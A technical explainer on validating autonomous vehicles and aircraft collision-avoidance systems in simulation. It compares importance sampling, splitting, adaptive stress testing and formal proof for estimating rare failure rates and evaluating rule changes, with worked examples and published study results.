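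Ord and colleagues do not conclude that low risks are impossible to prove. Two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong than either is alone. If two simulators each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten thousand. In the example, this reduces the overall risk to about one in 100 million. But simulators often share data and assumptions. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance of an error common to both, the overall risk is still about one in two million. Engineers therefore gain more from a second simulator built on different data and assumptions than from one that repeats the first one's assumptions.

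### Is it safer to compare two rules?

For many rule changes, designers do not need an absolute risk. Let *r₀* and *r₁* be the true risks under the old and new rules, and let the simulator multiply them by the factors *c₀* and *c₁*. The simulated ratio is then

c₁r₁ / c₀r₀ = (c₁ / c₀) × (r₁ / r₀).

If the simulator's estimates of the risk with and without a rule are off by the same factor, the error cancels in their ratio. This is how two teams could differ by a factor of four in their estimates of the risk remaining with TCAS II and still agree that the new reversal rule reduced it.

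The difference between the risks is less reliable than their ratio. In the rolling-stop example, the full stop led to 12 conflicts and the exception to 19. If the simulator shows only half the conflicts under each rule, the real numbers are 24 and 38. The ratio is unchanged, but the exception now adds 14 conflicts instead of seven. Designers need the difference to weigh the added conflicts against shorter journeys, so they also need an accurate estimate of the absolute level of risk.

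The possibility that the model is wrong also matters less when comparing two rules. If the simulation gives a 95 per cent probability that the new rule is safer, a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong hardly changes that figure. But the comparison does not show that either rule is safe enough.

The error does not cancel when only the new rule relies on something the simulator gets wrong. Suppose a simulator gives the car every cyclist's exact position. In a million approaches, the simulation produces 100 conflicts under the full-stop rule and 90 under the rolling-stop exception, which prevents some rear-end collisions. The real cameras miss a cyclist in 50 of these approaches. A car that rolls through comes into conflict with all 50, while a car that stops has time for a second look and avoids 45 of them. The real totals are 105 conflicts for the full stop and 140 for the exception,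 so the simulation results favor the wrong rule.

Something similar happened with the small car. In simulation on the harder course, the modular system had no failures in eight runs, while the end-to-end system failed all five of its runs. On the real track, the end-to-end system never failed and the modular system failed half the time. The real difference might be chance, since an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10, but the real runs don't support the modular system's large advantage in simulation. The two systems relied on different sensors, and the simulator reproduced each sensor badly in a different way.

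Two tests can also rank systems similarly overall even when the safety score from one is a poor predictor of results on the other. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the scores of eight driving systems on two benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The car's decisions affect what it sees next in Bench2Drive but not in NAVSIM. The overall rankings had a correlation of 0.90, though some systems changed places. NAVSIM's collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with success on Bench2Drive. Neither benchmark involves real driving, so the study shows how closely the two agree but not which is right.

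Before relying on a comparison, designers can list what the simulator must model accurately for the new rule that it did not need to for the old one. For the rolling stop, this includes how well the cameras detect cyclists from a moving car and how other drivers react when the car does not stop. Designers can test the cameras and the real perception software on a track with a dummy cyclist, then use the measured detection rate in the simulator. If the new rule still does better across the plausible range of rates, an error in the simulated detection rate is unlikely to have decided the result.

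## Can sampling be steered toward rare failures?

Yes, designers can use importance sampling or splitting. Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and corrects for this when counting failures. Splitting restarts runs from the moments when they came closest to failure. These methods can reduce the number of runs needed from hundreds of millions to a few hundred or a few thousand. But they have to reach every failure region, meaning every separate group of scenarios that ends in failure. If they miss one, the estimated failure rate is too low, and its calculated error may not reveal the problem.

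### How importance sampling works

Suppose a cyclist is present in 1 per cent of real approaches to a junction, and the designers put one in half of their simulated approaches. Cyclists are then 50 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each failure with a cyclist counts as 0.02 of a failure. Approaches without a cyclist have fallen from 99 to 50 per cent, so each failure in those approaches counts as 1.98 failures.

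In general, let d(x) be the probability density of scenario x in the scenario distribution, and q(x) its density in the distribution from which the designers actually draw, known as the proposal. If f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

p = ∫ f(x) d(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [d(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx.

The second form is an average over draws from the proposal, in which each failure has the weight w(x) = d(x) / q(x). With *n* runs, the estimate is

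p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

The importance-sampling estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal distribution gives some probability to every scenario that can fail. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the true failure probability, *p*, and a single run would give the exact answer. As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, nobody can build this proposal without already knowing *p*, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal proposal.

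### A failure in the tail of a normal distribution

Suppose a vehicle fails only when one random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, exceeds 5. The disturbance follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so the probability of failure is about 2.9 in ten million. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 350 million runs to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10 per cent.

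Now the designers draw from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead. Half of the runs fail, and the weight of a run is

w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

A failure at 5 counts as 3.7 millionths, and one at 6 as 0.025 millionths. The relative error depends on how much these weights vary:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × (average of w²f / p² − 1).

The average of w²f is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal exceeds 10, or about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p² gives 6.7, so the bracket is 5.7, and about 570 runs give a relative error of 10 per cent.

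### The region nobody knew about

Suppose the vehicle also fails when the disturbance falls below −4.5, and the designers do not know this. The true failure probability is then about 3.7 in a million. But a draw from the proposal has only about one chance in 10²¹ of falling below −4.5, so none of the 570 runs will test this failure. The designers still get an estimate of about 2.9 in ten million, about 13 times too low, and calculate its relative error as 10 per cent.

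The estimate is still correct on average, but that doesn't make it useful. A draw below −4.5 would have a weight of at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵, and a single one among the 570 would produce an estimated probability of nearly three trillion. The designers would need about 4 × 10²³ runs to bring the true relative error down to 10 per cent.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this pattern holds generally for two-sided failures of this kind. As the failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially. But the estimate settles on the probability of the known region, and the calculated error grows far more slowly, so the method looks efficient.

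This can reverse the conclusion about whether a rule change reduces failures. Suppose the old rule fails only above 5, and a new exception raises that limit to 5.2 but also causes failures below −4.5. If the designers use the proposal centred on 5 for both rules, the exception appears to cut failures by 65 per cent, when it actually makes them 12 times as frequent. A proposal built around the old rule's failures is poor at finding those the new rule introduces, because they lie elsewhere.

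If the designers knew about both regions, they could draw half of the scenarios around 5 and half around −4.5, and would need only about 940 runs for a relative error of 10 per cent.

### Learning the proposal from earlier runs

Real scenarios have too many variables for designers to choose a good proposal by hand. The cross-entropy method learns one in rounds:

1. Draw a few thousand scenarios from the current proposal, which at first is often the scenario distribution itself, and run them.
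2. Pick out the runs that came closest to failure, for example the worst 1 per cent.
3. Adjust the proposal to make scenarios like these more likely, weighting each run by d(x) / q(x) so that realistic ones count for more.
4. Repeat for many rounds, then draw a fresh sample from the best proposal to estimate the failure probability.

The name comes from the measure of mismatch between the proposal and the ideal that each adjustment tries to reduce.

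O'Kelly and colleagues used this method in 2018 to test driving systems among five other cars on a simulated stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. The scenarios had about 500 random quantities, of which 404 were settings of the neural network that drove the other cars. Under the learned proposal, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20 per cent faster.

They report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain sampling, but this figure counts the dangerous runs found. For the first driving system, which relied on lidar, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on how short a time to collision counted as dangerous. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the proposal before the final estimate's 100,000. Together, these 600,000 runs gave an estimate as precise as 1.6 million plain runs would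 at the top of the range, but only as precise as 200,000 at the bottom. For the second system, which used camera images, the team reused its settings, so learning took only 20,000 runs before a final sample of 50,000.

For the camera system, the importance-sampling estimate was lower than the plain Monte Carlo estimate at all four danger thresholds. The widest gap was between 19 dangerous runs per 100,000 with importance sampling and 43 with plain sampling, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Importance sampling would produce this pattern if it missed a region where dangerous runs occur, but chance could also produce it, because the plain estimate at that threshold rests on only about 22 dangerous runs and the four comparisons share the same samples.

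In another test, by Arief and colleagues, the method clearly missed a failure region. The problem had two such regions and a known answer. A proposal with a single normal distribution found only one region, and its estimate was about 50 per cent too low, although the calculated error was mostly below 5 per cent. A proposal that combined two normal distributions did well, but designers who don't know how many failure regions there are can't know how many distributions to combine.

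### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting needs no weights. The designers choose a score for how close a run has come to failure, such as the shortest time to collision, and set a series of thresholds. Suppose one run in ten crosses the first threshold, one in ten of those crosses the second, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a crash. The probability of a crash is then

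p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million.

With 1,000 runs per level, the designers first simulate every run to completion and keep the 100 that crossed the first threshold. They copy these up to the moment of crossing, making enough copies to have 1,000 runs again, and continue each copy with new random disturbances. About 100 of those will cross the second threshold, and the designers repeat the process.

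If the *n* runs at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be about 6 × 0.9 / (0.1*n*) = 54/*n*. A relative error of 10 per cent would then take 5,400 runs per level, or about 30,000 complete and partial runs in all. Plain Monte Carlo would need 100 million runs for the same error. The real error is larger because copies of the same run have the same beginning.

Splitting can also concentrate runs on one kind of failure and miss a more likely one. Suppose a car can crash by gradually closing on the car ahead, with a probability of one in a million per run, or by hitting a cyclist who swerves into its path, with a probability of one in 100,000. The time to collision shrinks steadily in the first kind of crash, passing every threshold, but stays long in the second until the cyclist swerves.

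In 99 of 100 repetitions, the first 1,000 runs contain no swerve. The later levels then start from runs in which the car is already close behind another, and the estimate is usually about one in a million, one-eleventh of the true probability. In the remaining repetition, a single swerve among the 1,000 runs raises the estimate to roughly one in a thousand. The average over many repetitions is correct, but designers who repeat the procedure three or four times will probably get similar estimates, all too low. In the two-region test by Arief and colleagues, splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low.

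### A test on four traffic rules

Innes and Ramamoorthy compared splitting with learned importance sampling in 2024. They wrote four traffic rules in a formal language that gives each run a score for how close it came to a violation, and used that score for splitting. This table shows violations per 100,000 lane changes, with the reported spread over five repetitions:

| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | Splitting | Cross-entropy importance sampling |
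|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 910 | 880 ± 620 | 0.7 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 200 | 150 ± 210 | less than 10⁻¹² |
| Do not hold up traffic | 360 | 470 ± 340 | less than 10⁻¹² |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 | 35 ± 180 | 0 |

The importance-sampling estimates are wrong by many orders of magnitude. On the third rule, the proposal produced more and more violations as it learned, while the estimated probability of a violation kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the proposal had learned to produce a small set of very unlikely violations and rarely produced the common ones.

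Splitting came much closer on the first three rules. Its estimate for the rarest was about seven times too high, and the spread was several times larger than the estimate. Results also depended on how many runs the method discarded at each stage. If it discarded too few or too many, all the surviving runs could end up with the same score, which left no way to choose which to restart.

Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that splitting gave better estimates than plain sampling in fewer simulations, but the table only weakly supports this. Their plain-sampling baseline had only 250 runs. Splitting started with 250 and replaced a tenth of them at each stage, so reaching the third rule's probability took about 53 stages and 1,300 restarts. About 1,600 plain runs would have given a relative error of about 40 per cent on that rule, less than half the spread of the splitting estimates. The restarted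 runs were shorter, which offsets part of the difference. Splitting is more useful when failures are so rare that plain sampling finds none.

### Many disturbances and long runs

A cautious designer might use a wide proposal distribution instead of aiming at one region. In the example with failures above 5 and below −4.5, a normal proposal centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4 samples both regions, and about 3,900 runs give a relative error of 10 per cent.

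This stops working when there are many disturbances. Suppose the scenario has nine more disturbances that do not affect failure, and the designers widen all ten because they cannot tell which ones matter. The weight of a run is now the product of ten factors, nine of which only add noise. The designers would need about 54 million runs, twice as many as with plain Monte Carlo.

Long runs have the same effect, because every time step brings new disturbances. If a learned proposal is slightly off, so that each step raises the average squared weight by 10 per cent, the number of runs needed rises about sevenfold over 20 steps, 14,000-fold over 100 steps and 190-million-fold over 200.

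Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, reduce the mismatch by letting the proposal depend on the current state. A neural network looks at the state *s* at each step and chooses the distribution of the next disturbance. For a pendulum that a controller is trying to keep upright, it learns to push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right. The weight of a run with *T* steps is

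w = [d(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] × … × [d(x_T | s_T) / q(x_T | s_T)].

The tests covered the pendulum, a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a system that stops a fighter jet from hitting the ground. The runs lasted 20 to 200 steps, and the failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per trial, including the learning runs, the average error over ten trials was at most 6 per cent on each problem. The comparison can't reliably show much smaller errors, because the reference values came from 10 million plain runs and have errors of 4 to 7 per cent themselves. Judging by the spread between trials, the 50,000 runs were as precise as about 600,000 plain runs on the aircraft problem and 14 million on the pendulum, which is 12 to 280 times as many.

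A cross-entropy proposal that ignored the state pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimate was 54 per cent too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points over the ten trials.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 tried other ways to avoid the problem of weights. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino used no weights. They note that importance sampling over long runs can produce probability estimates outside the range from 0 to 1. Their method first searches for one likely failure, then makes small random changes to it and keeps those that lead to other plausible failures. To find the failure probability *p*, it moves in stages between the ordinary distribution and the failures, and estimates the logarithm of *p* directly. They tried it on two simple problems. A chain of small changes can still stay in the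 region where it started, so several starting points would be safer.

In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) address simulators so slow that designers can run them only a few hundred times. They fit a fast statistical model to the results, use it to guess where failures lie, and correct its errors with the simulator runs. They always draw some scenarios from the ordinary distribution so that the method keeps exploring. In one test with two variables, the five starting runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. For a failure probability of about 9 in 100,000, the estimate settled after about 200 runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need about a million for a relative error of 10 per cent.

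Renganathan and Booth prove that the method eventually explores every region, but the proof sets no limit on how many runs that takes. They tested it on problems with two to five variables. Their statistical model assumes that the outcome changes smoothly, but a control rule often switches abruptly when a condition becomes true. The model could have trouble predicting a narrow failure region just beyond such a switch.

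### What a guarantee requires

Deep-PrAE, a method by Arief and colleagues, gives a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. It assumes that making a dangerous scenario more extreme never makes it safe. Each safe run therefore rules out failure in every scenario that is milder in all respects. For example, if a car avoids a crash when the driver ahead brakes hard on a slippery road, it must also avoid one when the braking is weaker and the road is less slippery.

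The method treats everything outside these blocks as a possible failure. A neural network simplifies the boundary while keeping every possible failure outside it, and an optimiser finds the most likely point in each remaining region. The designers then sample from a combination of normal distributions, one centred on each point. If the assumption holds, the estimate has only a small probability of being too low by more than a given percentage, and the designers choose both figures. The method also assumes normally distributed disturbances, but *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to other distributions without heavy tails.

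In a test with one car following another, the method took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, while plain Monte Carlo would have taken 3.7 months. But even this example satisfied the assumption only approximately.

Many dangers in earlier cases violate this assumption. In a vertical chase, two aircraft are in danger because they descend at similar rates, and they could avoid a collision if one descended faster. A cyclist who reaches a junction two seconds earlier or later may miss the car. When the danger depends on timing or matching speeds, a safe run is weak evidence about runs with similar conditions.

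Certification work from April 2026 does without this assumption. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, learn a likely failure region, draw a share α of scenarios from it, and draw the rest from the ordinary distribution. The proposal density is then at least (1 − α) d(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no higher than

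p̂ + √( 2V ln(2/β) / n ) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where *V* is the sample variance of the weighted results. The runs have to be independent draws from a fixed proposal, and the designers must be able to calculate both densities. The bound holds even if the learned region misses some failures, as it did in their test on a simulated drone.

In that test, a million runs with importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38 per cent on the failure rate, compared with 1.43 per cent for plain sampling. The true rate was about 1.37 per cent. Failures that common are easy to count without importance sampling, because a million plain runs would produce about 13,700 of them.

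For much rarer failures, the last term of the formula, about 8.6W/n at 95 per cent confidence, becomes a problem. If half of the draws come from the learned region, W is 2, and this term alone stays above one in a million until designers have made about 17 million runs. By the rule of three, 3 million plain runs without a failure would establish the same limit. The certificate protects designers against a missed failure region, but for very rare failures it can require more runs than plain Monte Carlo.

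### Which checks reveal a missed region?

Designers who cannot afford a certificate can still test whether their estimate has left something out. The table applies several checks to the example in which they sampled around 5 and missed the failures below −4.5:

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the missed region? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated relative error | 10% | No |
| Ten repetitions with the same proposal | Ten similar estimates | No |
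| Average weight of all runs, which should be 1 | Typically about 0.02 | It shows poor coverage, but would do so even without a second region |
| Drawing 57 of the 570 runs from the ordinary distribution | No failure below −4.5 | About once in 5,000 attempts |
| 3,900 runs with the wide proposal | About 3.7 failures per million | Yes |
| A million plain runs | About 3.7 failures expected, against 0.3 if the estimate were right | Usually |

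The average weight measures how much of the ordinary distribution the runs have covered. A low value is a warning, but a value close to 1 does not prove safety, because runs with an average within 0.1 per cent of 1 could still have missed a region with a probability of one in a thousand, about 300 times that of the region missed here.

Designers learn more from repeated runs when they look at how the runs failed as well as how often. In the pendulum test, the ten cross-entropy estimates agreed closely, but a plot of the failures would have shown the pendulum falling to only one side. Nothing in the set-up favoured that side, so the missing falls would have been obvious. Driving scenarios rarely have this kind of symmetry, so missing failures are harder to notice.

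Comparing results with a second method can also expose the problem. In the car-following test by Arief and colleagues, splitting and a simple cross-entropy proposal both gave stable estimates. Proposals with many more components gave higher estimates, which suggested that the first two methods had missed some crashes. Plain sampling could not show which estimates were right because it found no crashes.

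To evaluate a rule change, designers can learn one proposal distribution from the old rule's failures and another from the new rule's, combine them, and test both rules on the same scenarios drawn from the combined distribution. This covers the failures that either search found. Designers should also reserve some ordinary Monte Carlo runs as a check, though even a million would almost certainly miss a region with a probability of one in a billion.

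## What does searching for failures show that sampling does not?

A search can find failures that millions of random runs would miss. It shows designers step by step how each failure happens, but not how often. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas importance sampling has to reach every important failure region.

### Finding, ranking and estimating

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Let x stand for all the disturbances in one run and p(x) for their probability density.

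1. Find any x that makes the system fail. Engineers call this falsification.
2. Among the x that make the system fail, find the one with the highest p(x).
3. Estimate the failure probability, which is the integral of p(x) over every x that makes the system fail.

The first task does not use probabilities, so a team can succeed at it and learn almost nothing about the third. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, using a simulated lunar lander that can miss its landing pad because of errors in its position and orientation readings. They estimated the failure probability at 5.6 in ten million from two billion plain runs, which would take 520 days on one processor core. They then trained a search method on the same lander with a budget of 100,000 runs. After training, the lander missed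 the pad in 91 per cent of the runs that the search controlled.

The search's 91 per cent failure rate is about 1.6 million times the true rate. It measures how well the search finds failures, and a much safer lander might have given the same figure. The search had also learned to produce only a narrow kind of failure. When the researchers compared its results with 1,000 failures from the plain runs, only about 3 per cent of the 1,000 resembled any that the search produced.

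### How adaptive stress testing works

The method in that example was adaptive stress testing, which aims at the second task. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it as follows:

1. At each time step, the learning program chooses the disturbances, such as a pilot's next change of vertical speed.
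2. The simulator applies them, and the system under test responds as it normally would.
3. The program receives the logarithm of the disturbances' probability density as a reward, so unlikely disturbances earn less.
4. If the run ends in failure, the program receives a bonus. Otherwise, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing.
5. After thousands of runs, the program returns the run with the highest total reward.

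The total for one run is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + B if the run fails, or Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it does not,

where sₜ is the situation at step *t*, *B* the bonus and *d* the miss distance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs the most probable earns the most. Suppose one failure needs ten unusual disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1. Another needs nine ordinary ones, each with a probability of 0.5, and a single rare one with a probability of 0.001. The logarithms add up to about −23 for the first and −13 for the second. The second failure wins, with a probability of about two in a million against one in ten billion.

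The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues began with a reward that penalised every safe run infinitely. Near misses and wide misses therefore received the same penalty, and the search was largely random.

The search tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xa. The prototypes were compiled programs that hid their internal state, so the search could not inspect a situation or return to it directly. Instead, it chose the seed of the random number generator at each step. Each seed fixes the disturbances for that step, so repeating a sequence of seeds recreates the same situation. Most runs used sequences that had earned high rewards, but some used sequences that the search had rarely tried.

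### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions between two aircraft, using 100 starting situations drawn from the 2008 US encounter model. With 2,000 runs per start, the search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starts. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per start, it found one from 25 of 100. In a separate two-aircraft test, plain Monte Carlo was given the same computing time as the search and found none.

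The 18 per cent is not a risk estimate either. A later version of ACAS Xa had a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters from the same model, a rate about a thousand times lower.

That rate also suggests that the comparison with plain Monte Carlo was somewhat unfair. If it applied here, 200,000 encounters, each with a new starting situation, would contain about 35 failures. It may not apply, because the search simulated perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, while the official safety evaluations included sensor errors. Still, a team that can run millions of plain simulations may find many failures without a search. The search is more useful for finding out whether and how a particular situation can go wrong.

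In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then followed an instruction to climb and flew towards it. Most failures combined several causes, such as a crossing like this and a turn that brought the aircraft together sooner.

The three-aircraft search exposed a problem in how the systems coordinate, which they do by exchanging messages in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In some runs, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew at the same vertical speed until two of them nearly collided. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. Sampling from the US encounter model could not have revealed it, because that model contains only pairs of aircraft.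 The search could find it only after the researchers added a third aircraft themselves.

Lipkis, Lee and colleagues later extended the method to small drones in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. They replaced the original search algorithm with a neural network and found failures much more effectively. They also point out that plain Monte Carlo often needs experts to direct it toward likely failures, which is awkward for independent testers looking for problems nobody foresaw.

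### Failures that only the new rule has

For a rule change, the designers mainly want to find induced failures, and differential adaptive stress testing searches for them directly. It runs two copies of the simulator, one with each rule, and gives both the same seeds. The final reward is

(B if the new rule fails, otherwise −d₁) − (B if the old rule fails, otherwise −d₀),

where d₁ and d₀ are the miss distances under the new and old rules. The program also earns the logarithms of the probability densities in both copies. The highest reward therefore goes to a probable scenario in which the new rule fails and the old one keeps everyone far apart. For the rolling stop, this would be an ordinary-looking approach in which only the car that keeps rolling comes into conflict with a cyclist.

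As in a paired comparison, the two copies can receive different disturbances once the systems behave differently. The search sets a new seed at every step, so using extra random numbers in one step does not change those in the next. The designers should still check that a failure comes from the rule and not from a difference in the disturbances.

In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used this method to look for encounters in which ACAS Xa failed and TCAS II version 7.1 did not. They searched from 2,700 starting situations with 3,000 paired runs each, or 8.1 million pairs in all. Each start took three hours on one processor, or about 11 months of processor time in total. They kept the ten best runs from each start. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and they came from only ten starts.

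In one of these encounters, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS II, which gave no advice, they passed safely. ACAS Xa told both pilots to level off, but they could not do so before they crossed in height. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought them back together. In other encounters, ACAS Xa gave its advice too late. It waits longer than TCAS II to avoid unnecessary alerts, and the search found encounters where waiting reduced safety.

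When the researchers reversed the roles, they found 39 runs from 22 starts in which only TCAS II failed. In one vertical chase, TCAS II reversed its advice so late that the aircraft crossed in altitude three times. Version 7.1 already contained the new reversal rule, so the rule had not removed every such failure.

Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that TCAS II had 39 per cent more of these failures, because plain sampling also favoured ACAS Xa. In nearly six million encounters from the US model, TCAS II had about 25 per cent more near mid-air collisions than ACAS Xa. But the two percentages measure different things. The search counts only failures that one system has and the other avoids, and up to ten of them can be variants of a single encounter. The count also depends on how easily the search can reach failures, which need not match how often they occur.

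### A commercial truck planner

Most early tests of these methods on cars used simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) tried two of the methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Its maker, Torc Robotics, helped fund the study and employed three of the nine researchers.

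In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway. The only random element is the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, and a failure is a collision between the two vehicles.

The first method was adaptive stress testing, and the second was diffusion-based failure sampling, which Delecki and colleagues had introduced. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling those it was trained on. Such models are best known for generating images, but here the examples are sequences of sensor errors. The researchers start with ordinary simulation runs, score each by how close the vehicles came to each other, and train the model on the most dangerous ones. The model then generates new sequences for the simulator, and the cycle repeats. This resembles the cross-entropy method, but the network can represent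 several unrelated kinds of failure at once. On the lunar lander, it found failures similar to 88 per cent of the known ones, compared with 3 per cent for adaptive stress testing.

| Method | Runs for learning | Runs in the final test | Collisions in the final test | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | none | 2,000 | 0 | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | about 284 | 14 hours |
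| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 9 | 17 hours |

Warner and colleagues write that both methods found failures in just 300 runs, but this count leaves out the 1,000 learning runs. They also used another 4,500 runs to try 15 settings for adaptive stress testing, at 300 runs each. By the rule of three, the 2,000 plain runs without a collision show only that the truck collides in fewer than about one in 670 such cut-ins. The collisions that the searches found are consistent with this limit and do not narrow the range of possible collision rates.

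Adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling found very different collisions. Adaptive stress testing repeated essentially one pattern of errors. Part of the pattern was unnecessary, because the errors first shifted the other vehicle to the right, although only a shift to the left was needed to cause a collision. Its log probability densities summed to an average of −2,870 per collision, compared with −1,491 for diffusion-based sampling. If the runs were equally long, a typical collision from the diffusion model would be about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as likely as one from adaptive stress testing.

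Warner and colleagues consider the diffusion model's collisions about as likely as the errors in plain runs. Their comparison makes the collisions look somewhat more likely than they are, because the totals for plain runs cover the whole scenario, while those for collision runs stop at the collision. Four of the nine collisions were physically unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough. The researchers blamed the planner for the other five. Another ten runs ended in near misses.

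Whether any of this could happen on a road depends on the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues set an upper limit on the typical size of these errors instead of measuring them, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. But their model draws a separate error at each moment, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A badly aligned sensor can err in the same direction for the whole manoeuvre. The model would give such a run of errors almost no probability, even if each error were small.

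### Proof in a simpler world

A search runs the real software, whereas a proof usually has to work with a simplified system. Both approaches contributed to the study of ACAS X. Lee and colleagues describe the proof by Jeannin and colleagues (2015), *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, which works in three steps:

1. Write equations for how two aircraft move when a pilot follows an idealised version of each advisory.
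2. Prove, with the help of a computer, from which positions and speeds each advisory always prevents a collision. These form its safe region.
3. Compare the advice of ACAS X with the safe regions, and flag each case in which it gives an advisory outside that advisory's region.

A simplified calculation shows what a safe region looks like. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, the aircraft will have gained 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the instruction. The instruction is therefore safe if the aircraft will take at least that long to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. This holds for every closing speed and angle of approach, including combinations that no simulation has covered.

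The comparison identified cases in which ACAS X's advice might not prevent a near mid-air collision. These cases are not necessarily faults, because the aircraft may be too close for any advice to help, or ACAS X may always act early enough to keep them out of that situation. Engineers can simulate the flagged cases to check whether they are faults.

Such a proof holds only under its assumptions. In this calculation, the 10.6 seconds no longer apply if the pilot waits seven seconds or the other aircraft starts to climb. The studies that Lee and colleagues describe covered only core components of ACAS X and generally used simple models of aircraft and pilots, because the full system was too complex. A system may also be safe even if the computer finds no proof.

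### Absurd scenarios and empty searches

A search may prove little, because almost any system fails if conditions are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into a car's lane at the last moment. Rewarding probable disturbances reduces this problem, but only as far as the probabilities are right. In some ACAS X failures, a pilot suddenly climbed or descended towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged this even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an earlier traffic warning that the simulator left out. In the differential study, they added a penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against the advice they receive, since the developers already knew about such cases. For driving, Corso and colleagues mention a similar penalty that keeps the other cars within traffic law.

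These filters can also remove real dangers. Some drivers do break traffic law, the Tupolev's crew near Überlingen descended against an advisory to climb, and another car did throw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. An event that is extremely unlikely by chance may also be easy for an attacker to arrange. Before discarding a scenario, designers can replay it with small changes. If the failure disappears when a cyclist arrives a tenth of a second later, it depended on an exact coincidence. If it persists across many changes, they have found a failure region and can estimate its probability with importance sampling. In a similar test with the truck, Warner and colleagues extracted typical error patterns from the collisions, and these patterns caused collisions again in every scenario they tried.

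A search that finds no failures may have missed them. For 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starts, Lee and colleagues could not say whether no failure was possible or the search had missed it. On the lunar lander, the cross-entropy method found no failures, although the plain runs had produced about 1,100. Results can also depend heavily on the search's settings. In the truck study, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 96 per cent of runs at one learning rate, which controls how strongly the program adjusts after each result, and in 3 per cent at a rate about three times higher. A team that tried only the higher rate might have thought the planner much harder to defeat.

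The rule of three does not apply to a search that finds no failures, because the runs are not independent draws from the scenario distribution. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly the tested scenarios cover the space of possible ones, but that space is usually far too large to cover fully. The lunar lander scenario has 400 random quantities, so testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take about 10¹²⁰ runs.

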